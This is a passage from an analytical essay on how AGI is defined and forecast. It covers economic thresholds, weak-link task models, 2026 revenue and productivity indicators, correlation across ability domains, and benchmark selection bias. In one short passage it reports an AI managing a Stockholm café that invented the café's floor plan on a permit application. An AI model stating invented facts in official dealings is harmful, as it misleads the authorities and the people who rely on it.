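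In programming, at least, practical use has followed the test scores. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" and expected them to need another decade. By December he had changed his mind after using newer agents for his own work, and many other programmers were delegating real projects to Claude. Coding tasks are more clearly defined than most work, so this is weak evidence about negotiation or management.

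Tests can also be harder than real work in some respects. A freelancer can send the client a question or a first draft, and a new employee can ask a colleague. The agents on the Remote Labor Index had no client to consult, and the models Epoch AI tested had one attempt and no help. Some of the failed work might have been acceptable after a short conversation, but the automation rate doesn't measure how much.

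The best evidence would come from repeating a test of messy tasks over time, and the Remote Labor Index comes closest to this. AI's odds of completing one of its projects rose about sevenfold in roughly eight months, whereas its score should have stayed near 2.5% if AI were improving only at clean tasks. If the odds kept rising at that rate, AI would complete half of the projects by about February 2027 and 90% by about the end of October 2027, so the date when AI can do "most" of them would differ by nine months depending on which threshold is used. This extrapolation relies on only two scores, and the later one came from a better setup and a larger budget, so the true rate is probably slower. Researchers can check the extrapolation in November 2026, when the best models should complete about a third of the projects.

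## Economic definitions and the tasks that hold output back

Economic definitions set the threshold at some change in profits, growth or the division of income. This captures how much difference AI makes by doing tasks, which a count of the tasks it can do doesn't show. Forecasters don't have to choose the domains or the human baseline, because buyers and employers decide which abilities are worth paying for. But the date AI reaches the threshold then depends on prices, competition and how fast companies change their habits, as well as on what AI can do.

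### The $100 billion clause

The best-known profit threshold for AGI comes from Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI, which for years provided that Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, points out that OpenAI's public definition, about outperforming people at most economically valuable work, was too vague to determine when that had happened. In December 2024, The Information reported that the companies had privately agreed that AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. According to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, this condition was in addition to the one about valuable work.

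The test concerned the *ability* to generate profit, so somebody would still have had to judge how much a system could earn before it did so. Profit is also a poor measure of ability because it depends on competition. Suppose an AI costs $50 billion to run and does work that would cost $500 billion if people did it. A company without rivals could charge almost $500 billion and make a profit of almost $450 billion. If five companies had equally good systems, competition would push the price towards $50 billion and they would earn very little, although their customers would be about $450 billion better off. Large profits do not require advanced AI either, since Apple has made roughly $100 billion in a single year, mostly from phones.

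OpenAI and Microsoft, which had billions of dollars at stake, later moved from a profit figure to a panel. Under the agreement that OpenAI (2025) announced in October of that year, independent experts would verify any declaration of AGI, and OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until they did so. Six months later, the companies stopped tying the payments to AGI. Microsoft (2026) says that the payments will continue through 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison takes this to be the end of the AGI clause.

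### Transformative AI and shares of income

Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition comparable to or larger than the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because this leaves much to judgement, he added a more detailed definition that an AI can meet in any of three ways. It could do everything human scientists do in developing a technology that drives such a transition. It could do the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016, or over half of the world's wages, unaided and at about the cost of employing people. Or it could itself be the decisive technology in the transition, for example as surveillance or autonomous weapons.

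The wage test measures ability, weighted by wages. It uses the jobs that existed in 2016, so the threshold doesn't move as work changes, and it doesn't require any employer to have adopted the system. The first, rough definition is about consequences. Karnofsky says that neither definition strictly implies the other, though he thinks a system that met the detailed one would quite likely meet the rough one. He also meant the term to include very uneven systems that lack many human abilities but have a large effect through a few domains, such as an AI that transformed materials science but couldn't follow a film.

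*The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) criticises the phrase "comparable to the industrial revolution" as hard to pin down. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser says that most people who hear the phrase imagine something much too small. He charted six measures of human power and well-being across recorded history, and the change that followed the Industrial Revolution was far larger than those around the Black Death or the two world wars. The world economy grew by well under 1% a year before industrialisation and has grown by around 3% a year in modern times. A similar jump from today's rate would mean growth of something like 30% a year, which would double the economy in under three years.

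Other definitions are based on income. A forecaster might say that AI has surpassed people when it earns a certain share of all income, or when it could replace labour that earns a certain share of wages. The first test can make a technology seem less important even as it improves. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) reports that the share of US private business income going to computers rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and then fell to 3.0%, although a chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s.

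### How tasks combine into output

The model that economists use for such questions explains why. It treats output as a combination of tasks with a constant elasticity of substitution:

Y = ( Σ αᵢ · yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ) )^(σ/(σ−1))

Here Y is output, yᵢ is how much of task i gets done, αᵢ is the task's weight, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If the weights add up to 1, this is the generalised mean with p = (σ−1)/σ. Fourati had to average over many values of p because his data gave him no basis for choosing among them. In the economy, the prices and quantities of goods, labour and machines provide evidence about σ.

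If σ is zero, tasks can't replace one another, and output equals the amount of the scarcest task, just as spare steering wheels don't make up for a missing engine. The formula is the harmonic mean when σ is one half and the geometric mean when σ is 1. Economists call tasks weak links when σ is below 1, because each is essential and a shortage of any of them limits total output.

Jones and Tonetti trace the idea to Michael Kremer's 1993 theory, named after the O-ring, the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In his version, the qualities of the tasks multiply, so one botched task ruins otherwise excellent work. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied the task model to AI in 2019. They showed that growth could explode if AI automated everything, including research, but that a few tasks left to people could limit growth however good machines became at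 the rest.

Suppose an economy has ten equally important tasks, with one worker producing one unit of each, so output is 1. AI then makes nine of the tasks free and unlimited, and all ten workers move to the tenth, which now produces 10 units. If σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is zero, output equals the quantity of the scarcest task, so it rises to 10. If σ is one half, output is the harmonic mean of nine infinite quantities and one 10. The reciprocals of the infinite quantities are zero, so output is 10 ÷ (1/10), or 100. In general, for σ below 1, output rises by a factor of 10^(1/(1−σ)).

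| Elasticity of substitution | Output if all workers move to the last task | Output if no workers can move |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 times | Unchanged |
| 0.3 | 27 times | 2.7 times |
| 0.5 | 100 times | 10 times |
| 0.61 | 367 times | 37 times |
| 1 or more | No limit | No limit |

The last column shows that, at every elasticity below 1, an economy that can't retrain its workers ends up with a tenth as much output as one that can. At an elasticity of zero, it gains nothing.

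No real task becomes free and unlimited, however. Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) applies the same ceiling to AI research, with an elasticity of 0.61, and adds a limit on how much work AI can do. With nine-tenths of tasks automated and σ at one half, his formula gives a rise of about 11, 55 and 93 times when AI supplies 10, 100 and 1,000 times as much labour as people do, respectively. Automating more tasks raises the ceiling, but the economy gets near it only with a great deal of AI labour. Tadepalli finds that AI research could speed itself up indefinitely on fixed hardware only if AI both takes over more tasks and gets more work out of each chip. Both conditions held in 49% of his simulations, and progress per chip was the tighter constraint in 80%.

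### What the elasticity seems to be

Jones and Tonetti set σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, at 0.3. Nobody measures it directly, so they infer it from the elasticity between capital and labour, which has a large literature. They cite a meta-analysis with a mean of 0.3, and newer estimates of 0.4 to 0.5 and of 0.5 to 0.7. In their model these figures are upper limits on σ, because a measured elasticity also includes firms' ability to shift tasks from workers to machines. The shrinking income of computers also suggests that σ is low. When tasks are weak links, making one input hugely abundant lowers its price by a larger factor than its quantity rises, so its total income falls.

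In the ten-task example, elasticities from 0.3 to 0.7 imply gains from 27 times to more than 2,000 times. So the evidence rules out unlimited gains fairly well, if the past is a guide, but leaves the size of the limit very uncertain. The estimates also come from machines that each did a few things. A technology that let companies redesign their products around whatever it couldn't do would act like a higher elasticity, and there are no historical examples of that.

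An elasticity of 0.3 between tasks in the US economy describes how much output suffers when a task is scarce. It doesn't mean that p should be −2.3 when averaging a model's scores for memory and mathematics, because different jobs draw on those abilities in very different proportions.

### Superhuman and economically modest

With these numbers, AI could exceed people at every cognitive task and still fall far short of an economic threshold. Jones and Tonetti suppose that AI does all the cognitive work that now earns a third of GDP, with infinite productivity. With σ at 0.3, output rises by less than a fifth, or about nine years of growth at 2%. Infinite productivity in software alone, which is about 2% of GDP, raises output by less than 1%.

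That calculation holds everything else constant, including the displaced workers. If those workers doubled the labour available for the remaining human tasks and did them equally well, the same formula gives a gain of about 48%, or roughly twenty years of ordinary growth. That is a large gain, but far smaller than the gains from an industrial revolution. By most cognitive definitions, such a system would be well past AGI.

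The bigger effects come from automating more tasks over time, and from using the extra output to find new ideas that automate still more. Jones and Tonetti simulate two versions of this loop. If machines keep improving relative to people at the rate seen across US business since 1950, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% in 2040, and incomes become infinite before 2060 unless people must always do some essential tasks. Even this faster version doesn't reach 30% growth until between 2040 and 2060.

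Bayesian Investor, in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), expects at least 30% growth by 2040, because automation will happen earlier than Jones is willing to imagine. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces much of the gap between economists and AI executives to weak links. Both sides accept that growth explodes once the last weak links are gone, but they disagree about how soon that will happen. Jones and Tonetti take the pace of automation from the past seventy years, and a reader who believes the AI Futures Project's dates for automated research has no reason to accept that pace. But that reader still has to explain how quickly automated research would lead to machines that can rewire a house or calm a patient with dementia, two tasks that Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep doing for decades.

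AI can also reach an economic threshold early if companies can do without the tasks it is bad at. A firm whose AI handles phone calls badly can ask customers to write instead. Karnofsky's other routes to transformative AI don't need broad ability.

Jones observes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that economic weak links slow the benefits of AI and may speed up the risks. An attacker needs to break only one link, so an AI that is superhuman at software alone could do great damage to the financial system long before it had much effect on GDP.

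### Who gains when one task is left

Weak links also affect wages. In the ten-task example, nine tasks cost nothing, so under competition the workers on the tenth receive all the income, and their pay rises as much as output. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes the same mechanism. When AI can fully take over only some essential tasks, workers move to the rest, where labour is scarce and highly paid. The bottleneck shifts from people to physical capital only when AI can do all the essential tasks.

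*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) models a single job in which task qualities multiply. When a machine takes over one task, the worker has more time for the rest. Suppose a worker has eight hours for two tasks, the quality of each equals the hours spent on it, and the value of the result is the product of the two qualities. Spending four hours on each gives 4 × 4 = 16. If a machine does the first task at quality 3, below the worker's 4, the worker can spend all eight hours on the second, and the value rises to 3 × 8 = 24. Leaving pay aside, a machine that also took over the second task would need to reach quality 8 to match this, twice the worker's quality before any automation.

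So a machine can be worth using on the first task before it reaches human level, but not on the last task until it is well beyond the original human level. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that when tasks depend on one another, exposure indices, which add up how much of a job AI affects, overstate how many people AI will displace.

Improving AI in its weak domains could help or hurt workers. *The Turing Valley* (Ide and Talamàs, 2026) models problems that need two kinds of knowledge, with AI ahead of people in one and behind in the other. Machines attempt the problems, and people help with the ones machines can't solve. In this model, improving AI where it is already strong always raises labour income, because people get fewer requests for help with problems they can't solve either. Improving AI where it is weak lowers labour income if a person and a machine can each supply half of an answer, because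 machines then need less of the help people can give. In that case, workers as a group earn most if AI's abilities stay uneven. If the whole answer has to come from one or the other, the effect can go either way, and it is positive when AI is far enough ahead in its strong domain.

### The indicators in late 2026

The most dramatic economic figures are for revenue. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about twelve times as much as a year earlier, according to Fortune's November report on its securities filing. Quarter-on-quarter growth slowed from about 144% to about 47%. In July, Wiblin noted that if Anthropic's growth over the preceding months somehow continued, its revenue would be as large as the world economy in early 2028. At 47% a quarter, it would reach that size in mid-2031. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November and had hardly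 moved in two months, Fortune reported in December, citing The Wall Street Journal, though OpenAI describes itself as "rapidly growing".

Revenue is good evidence that customers find AI useful, particularly as Anthropic doesn't seem to sell it below the cost of running it. Wiblin puts Anthropic's gross margin on serving its models at over 70% in May 2026, up from 38% a year before. He also reports that the rent for an Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, had risen by half since the previous December, although better chips were available. But revenue doesn't show whether an AI replaces an accountant or helps one, and it leaves out any value customers get beyond what they pay. The AI Futures Project uses revenue to estimate when coding will be automated, and by that method a price war would look like a slowdown in ability. Revenue is also still small. Based on Fortune's figure for Anthropic and The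 Next Web's for OpenAI, the two companies together took in about $27 billion in the third quarter, less than 0.1% of world output.

Faster productivity growth would be the most direct sign of a transformation, but it has not appeared. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher than a year earlier, at the low end of its range over the past two years and close to the post-war average. The economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter, but Axios attributed the upward revision to that figure to consumer spending and AI-fuelled business investment. Building a data centre adds to GDP whether or not the models it runs are useful.

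Productivity figures would not show when AI matches people. Jones and Tonetti show that a firm switches a task from workers to machines when the two cost the same, so the switch itself does not raise productivity. The gain comes in later years, as the machines improve faster than the workers would have. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if US businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, at least 87% of the productivity growth up to 2023 would have been lost.

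A quarter of US firms use AI, as do more than 60% of those in computing and publishing, according to Census Bureau survey figures that Fortune reported in December. A firm counts as a user whether its AI drafts one letter a week or runs the accounts department, so the figures measure how widely AI has spread and are almost no guide to how good it is. McKinsey's August survey, *The state of AI in 2026*, comes closer to measuring effects. It found that 37% of companies reported some effect of AI on operating profit, the same share as before.

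Labour's share of income has fallen, as people who expect AI to replace workers would predict. The International Business Times reported in December that employee pay and benefits were 49.6% of US gross domestic income in the third quarter, which puts 2026 on course to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. AI may be part of the reason, but the shift predates the technology. In the data that Jones and Tonetti use, capital's share of private business income rose from 33% in 2000 to 42% in 2023. In the weak-link model, labour's share falls while machines take over tasks at a cost near the workers' own, and can rise again once those machines become very cheap. If a forecaster sets the threshold for labour's share at, say, 40%, interest rates or monopoly profits might push the share below it, or the share might never fall that far even in an economy where AI does nine-tenths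 of the work.

### Slow adoption or inflated scores

People who think AI has already surpassed human ability can reply that these indicators measure habits rather than intelligence. A company that adopts a general-purpose technology first has to retrain staff and reorganise work. Statisticians mostly don't count this effort as investment, so measured productivity stagnates or dips before it rises. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call this usual pattern a productivity J-curve, as *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) recounts. Factories took decades to gain much from electric motors because the gains depended on new layouts. Morris and colleagues similarly say that any measure of AI based on its use in the economy will "by definition" lag behind ability.

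The opposing argument is that adoption is the best check on inflated benchmarks. Customers keep paying each month only if the system can handle unclear instructions and the company's own files, at a lower price than the alternative. On this view, flat productivity is a reason to doubt that a record index score means what it seems to.

Slow reorganisation and the limits of the models each explain some of the gap between AI's measured abilities and its effect on output. Their shares can be estimated by looking where adoption faces the fewest obstacles. A company founded in 2026 has no old processes to reorganise. If slow reorganisation explains most of the gap, new firms should be producing far more per worker than established competitors in the same trade, and taking their customers. If new firms hire accountants, sales staff and project managers in much the usual numbers, the models probably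 can't yet do those jobs. Software developers and AI companies adopt new models within days, and in their work the models' ability and use seem to have risen together. Rules, liability and physical work hold back adoption in law, medicine and construction, so low adoption there is much weaker evidence about what the models can do.

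## From a date for each domain to a date for all of them

With an economic threshold, buyers decide how to combine AI's abilities. A forecaster can instead estimate when AI will match people at each ability, such as mathematics, drawing up a budget or judging a client's mood, and then combine the dates. Each date is uncertain, so the combined forecast depends on whether AI is likely to reach human level in these domains together.

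### Earliest, middle and latest dates

AI surpasses people in at least one domain on the earliest date on the list, in most domains on a date near the middle, and in all of them on the latest date. The latest date is never earlier than the average, and adding a domain can make it later but not earlier.

Uncertainty spreads these dates out even when the forecasts for the domains are identical. Suppose a forecaster's best guess for each of ten domains is the start of 2032, and the uncertainty around it follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of three years. If the domains are independent, the first will probably reach human level around the middle of 2027, the eighth around the end of 2033 and the last around the middle of 2036. With twenty domains, the last date moves to around the middle of 2037, because a longer list is more likely to include a domain that falls far behind its forecast.

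The same thing happens with probabilities for a fixed year. Suppose each of ten domains has an 80% chance of reaching human level by then. If the domains are independent, the probability that all ten reach it is 0.8^10, or about 11%. If either all of them reach it or none does, the probability is 80%.

Real domains are probably somewhere in between. Suppose there is a 60% chance that a shared cause, such as a much better training method, arrives in time and gives every domain a 98% chance. Without it, each has a 53% chance. Each domain still has an 80% chance overall, but the combined results change:

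| Domains at human level by the given year | Independent | One shared cause | All move together |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 80% |
| At least six | 97% | 78% | 80% |
| At least eight | 68% | 63% | 80% |
| All ten | 11% | 49% | 80% |

The last row varies most, so a forecast for all ten domains depends on correlation far more than a forecast for eight. Correlation also lowers the chance that at least six domains cross the threshold in time, because domains that move together may all be late.

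The chance for all ten could be below 11%. Companies have limited chips and staff, so work on one domain may take them away from another. If exactly two of the ten always missed the deadline, and each domain was equally likely to be one of them, each would have an 80% chance of meeting it, but the chance that all ten did would be zero.

### Why domains might arrive together

These calculations depend on whether forecast errors are correlated across domains. If AI reaches human level in mathematics two years earlier than expected, for example, a forecaster has to decide whether to bring forward the date for project management too.

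Some causes of progress, such as larger training runs and better general methods, help nearly every domain. Khoja and Hiscott call such upstream progress "a tide that lifts many boats". Automated AI research would be the strongest shared cause if it works as the AI Futures Project expects.

In January 2026, Cotra published forecasts for the year in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. She gave a 10% chance that AI would almost fully automate AI research by the end of the year, and a 5% chance that AI would beat the world's leading expert in every domain. The main route she saw to the second outcome was automated research in the middle of the year, which would be a shared cause of gains across domains. If she had treated dozens of fields as independent, the chance of beating the top expert in all of them would have been practically zero, so almost all of the 5% comes from that shared cause.

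Other obstacles affect only one or a few domains. Wiblin reports that the best predictor of how fast AI improves at a task seems to be how much quick feedback the task gives. Nobody outside the AI companies knows how much training on checkable tasks such as code improves a model at tasks that no program can check. If the effect is weak, he expects AI to become superhuman at programming but remain mediocre at running a small business. If it is strong, scaling up the current kind of training might be enough to bring AI to human level at both.

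AI can also lag in a domain because companies have given it low priority. Khoja and Hiscott noted in 2025 that the voice models of a startup, Sesame AI, were far better than those of the leading companies, and concluded that the leading companies hadn't made audio a priority. A gap like that could close within months once a company decides to work on it, but nobody can predict that decision from AI's progress in mathematics.

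Recent history offers some support for the view that shared causes drive progress. Before programmers began handing whole projects to AI agents in late 2025, many people had said this would require progress on continual learning (the ability to keep learning from experience after training) or on models' understanding of the physical world. Wiblin saw no such progress, and the best explanation he knows is more computing power and more reinforcement learning. These shared causes got around obstacles that seemed to need their own solutions, but did not remove them. This supports earlier forecasts for useful agents, but not for AI that meets a definition requiring continual learning.

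### Khoja and Hiscott's list of gaps

Khoja and Hiscott moved more explicitly from a list of domains to a date. In October 2025 they took the AGI score and considered only those of its ten abilities where models had lost many points. They then sorted the advances still needed into three sizes. "Business as usual" means steady engineering with known methods. A standard breakthrough is on the scale of OpenAI's first reasoning models in 2024, and a paradigm shift is on the scale of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. They judged the date from the mix of sizes.

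They expected business-as-usual progress to close six of the seven gaps: reasoning, vision, hearing, speed, working memory, and recalling facts without inventing them. They thought the seventh, long-term memory storage, which they treat as continual learning, needed a standard breakthrough, and that none needed a paradigm shift. Khoja gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model with an AGI score above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. He later wrote that newer models had made him more confident in this forecast.

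No formula connects the classes to the dates, but one can check what the dates require. If each of the six routine gaps had an independent 95% chance of closing by the end of 2028, the chance that all six close would be 74%. The breakthrough would then need a 68% chance to bring the overall probability to 50%. (The true requirement is somewhat lower, since reaching a score of 95% leaves room for a few lost points.) That is high for an advance that nobody had made, but not absurd, given how many laboratories were working on it.

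The two dates also imply a yearly chance of about 20% until the end of 2028 and about 37% after that. A rising yearly chance makes sense when several things have to happen, because in the early years at least one of them usually hasn't happened yet.

The forecast can't yet be compared with actual scores because Hendrycks and colleagues list none for the 2026 models, but the individual gaps are easier to check.

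Visual reasoning was improving quickly when Khoja and Hiscott wrote. On the spatial test where people average 88.9%, GPT-4o scored 43.8% in May 2024 and GPT-5 scored 70.8% in August 2025. A straight line through those two results reaches the human average in June 2026. A later test, *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026), suggests that vision as a whole had not caught up by then. It contains 2,876 questions about images, each of which three ordinary people had answered correctly on their own. The best of eight models, GPT-6 Astra, scored 65.6%, even though a model got credit if any of its three tries was right. It scored 83.4% at telling fine details apart and 27.5% at counting.

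Intuitive physics is the sense of how objects move, fit together and block one another. Khoja and Hiscott relied on *IntPhys 2*, a test from Meta that shows videos of possible and impossible events. Most models did no better than chance, while people were nearly perfect. Khoja and Hiscott still expected ordinary engineering to produce large improvements.

*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a newer test of similar abilities, contains 522 questions about what an image or video implies, such as whether a car would fit between two parked ones. On the physical and spatial questions, people scored 94.9% and GPT-6 Astra scored 53.6%. GPT-5.6 Sol, a few months older, scored 26.3%. The gap between people and models is still large, but the doubling between two models from one company is consistent with Khoja and Hiscott's optimism. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra came out after the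 test and may have narrowed the gap further.

Guo and colleagues also sorted 8,573 wrong answers by cause. Models misread something visible in 53% of them and missed something implied in 41%, while faulty reasoning accounted for only 5%. This fits Khoja and Hiscott's view that models' remaining trouble with visual puzzles came more from perception than logic. It also suggests that longer thinking won't close the gap. Guo and colleagues found that more reasoning effort and tool use each helped only modestly.

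The evidence is thinner on hallucination, when a model confidently states invented facts. Khoja and Hiscott thought ordinary engineering could solve the problem because Anthropic's models hallucinated far less often than GPT-5, though still more than people. Much of the evidence since then is anecdotal. Wiblin describes an AI that manages a café in Stockholm, hiring the staff and ordering the food. When it applied for permission to put tables outside, it invented the café's floor plan. One such incident can't show whether the rate of hallucination has fallen.

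### Continual learning, a domain that began at zero

The blog post *Continual Learning* argues that no one can confidently date AGI while the models score zero on long-term memory storage. Forecasters can extrapolate from past progress in language or vision, but not in a domain that has shown no progress. The post adds that storing memories would not be enough, because a system also has to learn from them, generalise and adapt.

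The argument shows that a forecaster can't extrapolate, but they could still base a probability on how often breakthroughs of the required size have occurred, or on how many laboratories are working on this one. The argument applies equally to anyone who is confident that continual learning will take decades. It justifies a wide range of dates, and a single domain with a wide range can dominate the forecast for all of them. If AI has an independent 95% chance of surpassing humans by a given date in each of nine domains and a 50% chance in the tenth, it has a 32% chance of surpassing them in all ten. Raising the nine to 99% increases that chance only to 46%.

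*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) has since tested whether experience makes an AI system better at later tasks of the same kind. In one task, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with cryptic labels. An agent that remembers what the labels mean needs fewer searches for each later question. Halfway through, the database changes, and some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

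The researchers run each system twice, once with its accumulated experience and once starting fresh on every question. With average rewards r(experienced) and r(fresh), and a maximum possible reward of r(max), the gain is:

gain = (r(experienced) − r(fresh)) / (r(max) − r(fresh))

A system that scores 0.4 without experience and 0.55 with it has a gain of 25%, because it has closed a quarter of the gap to a perfect score of 1. This measure separates learning from ability, since a model gets no credit for already being good at databases. The highest gain in June 2026 was 25.4%, by Claude Sonnet 4.6 with only a full record of its earlier work in view. Systems built specially to manage memories did worse, and the most expensive of them gained 8.6%. The models often persisted in early mistakes after feedback had pointed them out.

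*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) is closer to office work. Its 120 tasks cover 89 professional roles. Each task has five assignments, and an agent has to pass one to unlock the next. The best system, Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's coding software, passed 47.7% of the 600 assignments and all five in 23.3% of the tasks.

Those figures make the agents look weaker than they are, because one failure ends the sequence. An agent that passed 75% of the assignments it reached would clear about 46% of the total and finish about 24% of the tasks. Low scores could therefore occur even if agents learn between assignments, and the test has no comparison with a fresh start to show whether they do. Its most direct evidence on learning is that letting agents revise their work after detailed feedback raised completion by a median of 5.3 percentage points.

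*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) describes other tests of continual learning in coding, research and forecasting world events. If researchers repeat them on new models, they will have a trend for continual learning within a year or two. But all the systems in the *Continual Learning Exam* kept their internal settings fixed and learned by keeping notes and files. Khoja and Hiscott would call much of that a contortion, so a system could do well on the new tests and still earn few points for storage in the AGI score.

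### Weak spots nobody has listed

A forecast built from a list of gaps also depends on the list being complete. GPT-5 got full marks in the AGI score for understanding other people's beliefs, so this ability was not among Khoja and Hiscott's gaps. When Guo and colleagues tested social understanding with images and videos a year later, it was the weakest of their four areas for 21 of 25 models. GPT-6 Astra scored 46.1%, against 89.1% for people. The full marks were probably correct for the earlier tests, but those tests didn't measure how models would do with a scene instead of a written story.

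Some weaknesses stay hidden because a more basic one makes the system fail first. Wiblin describes a project called the AI Village, which gives models real tasks such as raising money for charity. In earlier years the models forgot what they were doing, and people had to step in. Newer ones remember the task, but they spend too much time planning and too little acting. An AI that runs a shop in San Francisco handles the daily work tolerably but gives almost no thought to long-term strategy, a weakness nobody could have observed in a system that forgot its task within an hour.

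Leaving out domains can change a forecast a great deal. In the example with a shared cause, the probability that all ten domains reached human level was 49%. If the list had missed two domains, each with an independent 50% chance of reaching human level, the probability for all twelve would be 12%.

A method ecologists use to estimate fish populations would give a rough idea of how many weaknesses are still unlisted. Suppose team A lists ten weaknesses and team B, working separately, lists twelve, with six on both lists. Team B found six of team A's ten, so its twelve are probably about 60% of all the weaknesses, which puts the total at about 20. The teams have listed 16 between them, so about four are missing. This estimate is likely to be too low, because both teams will notice the most obvious failures.

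### How the forecasts have fared

Cotra's January forecasts included ten specific tasks, all of which she was fairly sure AI couldn't yet do. She gave five of them about an 80% chance by the end of 2026 and the other five about 20%. In Planned Obsolescence (2026), she scored them as of 13 August, with a lot of help from two AI models:

| Area | Task with an 80% chance | By August | Task with a 20% chance | By August |
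|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Pokémon, as well as a ten-year-old | Done | *Slay the Spire 2*, as well as a top player | Not yet |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Clearly not |
| Video | A coherent four-minute film | Close | A ten-minute film fit for a festival | Not yet |
| Game design | A simple two-hour story game | Probably done | A ten-hour game as good as a favourite of hers | Clearly not |
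| Mathematics | The hardest problem at the 2026 olympiad | Done | A paper for a top journal | Done "in spirit" |

If Cotra's probabilities were right, AI should complete about four of the likelier tasks and one of the others by the end of December. With four and a half months left, it had completed or probably completed three of the likelier ones, was close on a fourth, and had arguably completed the mathematics paper. Cotra estimated that AI was reaching her milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. She noted that she had picked tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which favours AI.

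The birthday party is an instructive failure. Cotra thought every component of the task seemed to be within AI's reach, from the invitations to the cake, yet she couldn't find an example of an AI doing the whole thing. (It may be that nobody has wanted to spend that much effort and money on automating a children's party.)

Her errors give some evidence on whether progress in different domains tends to differ from forecasts in the same direction. In 2026 mathematics was well ahead of her forecasts, games were somewhat ahead, logistics and video were roughly on track, and no area was clearly behind. For 2025 she had overestimated progress on every benchmark in a forecasting survey except FrontierMath, where the best score rose from about 2% to 24% a week after she answered. If the errors were independent across domains, one would expect a more even mix of overestimates and underestimates in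 each year. But a forecaster's general optimism can also make her wrong in the same direction everywhere, and two years of one person's forecasts aren't enough to distinguish that from a real link between domains.

Cotra's forecast for the overall index was also too low. In January she expected the record on the Epoch Capabilities Index to reach 169 by the end of December. Epoch AI's published scores rose from 155 in December 2025 to 162 in June, about 15 points a year and almost exactly the pace she had assumed, so her forecast still looked accurate in June. Then Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 in November, though re-estimating the scale may account for a few points of that rise.

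Several well-known gaps closed within months. One was Pokémon, the children's game that Todd had cited in April. Claude Opus 4.7 finished *Pokémon Red* in May, after about 112,000 steps over several months, and Claude Fable 5 finished *Pokémon FireRed* in June in about 50 hours. On SimpleBench, a text test of everyday reasoning and trick questions, the human baseline is 83.7%, from a sample of only nine people. The claim on its website that people outperform every model has since been crossed out. On ARC-AGI-3, the best systems went from below 1% to beyond human efficiency in about six months, with the right supporting software.

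AI models still trail people at running a business. In the simulation Vending-Bench 2, models start with $500 and try to make money from a vending machine. Wiblin reports that their typical final balance rose from about $1,000 to about $10,000 in a year, but the test's creators think a good human player could make over $60,000. The café in Stockholm opened with $18,000 and had $2,000 two months later, though this is weaker evidence of a gap than it sounds, because most new cafés run by people also fail eventually.

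The tasks where AI caught up quickly have clear goals and quick feedback, and most of the tasks where it still lags do not. Forecasters who class a gap as routine engineering should therefore ask whether attempts at the task can be scored automatically. By that standard, Khoja and Hiscott's visual gaps look easier to close than long-term memory, because a count of the eggs is either right or wrong, whereas the value of a remembered lesson may appear only weeks later.

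### Tests built from what models fail

A forecaster can also overestimate the remaining gaps, because researchers often build new tests from questions that current models get wrong. Reviewers for *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) had instructions to discard any exact-answer question that a model had got right. GPT-4o scored 2.7% on the finished exam and OpenAI's o1 about 8%. The University of Sydney's *AI is failing Humanity's Last Exam* (2026) explains that "the low scores were the point". The exam's makers thought models might pass 50% by the end of 2025, and the best score in February 2026 was 48.4%, according to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026).

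Many of the tests behind the list of gaps have some version of this bias. The questions in SimpleQA, the test of obscure facts on which GPT-5 did so badly, were collected adversarially against GPT-4's answers, according to *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* (2026). Su and colleagues removed questions that models already answered reliably, and the seed questions that Kelly and colleagues chose for *Humanity's First Exam* have the same bias. Google DeepMind is offering $50,000 in prizes to people who find tasks that the best models still fail, Rojas reports. When models master a test, its publishers often replace it. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis swapped three such tests in its index for less familiar ones.

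This way of choosing questions exaggerates both the gap and how fast it closes. Suppose a model always gets 500 of 10,000 questions wrong, gets another 1,000 right half the time, and always gets the rest right, so its accuracy is 90%. A researcher runs it once and builds a test from the 1,000 or so questions it fails. The model's score on the new test is zero by construction, although it could have answered about half of the questions. If the same model takes the test again, it scores about 25% without having improved. A forecaster who draws a line from zero through the next model's score would count those 25 points as progress.

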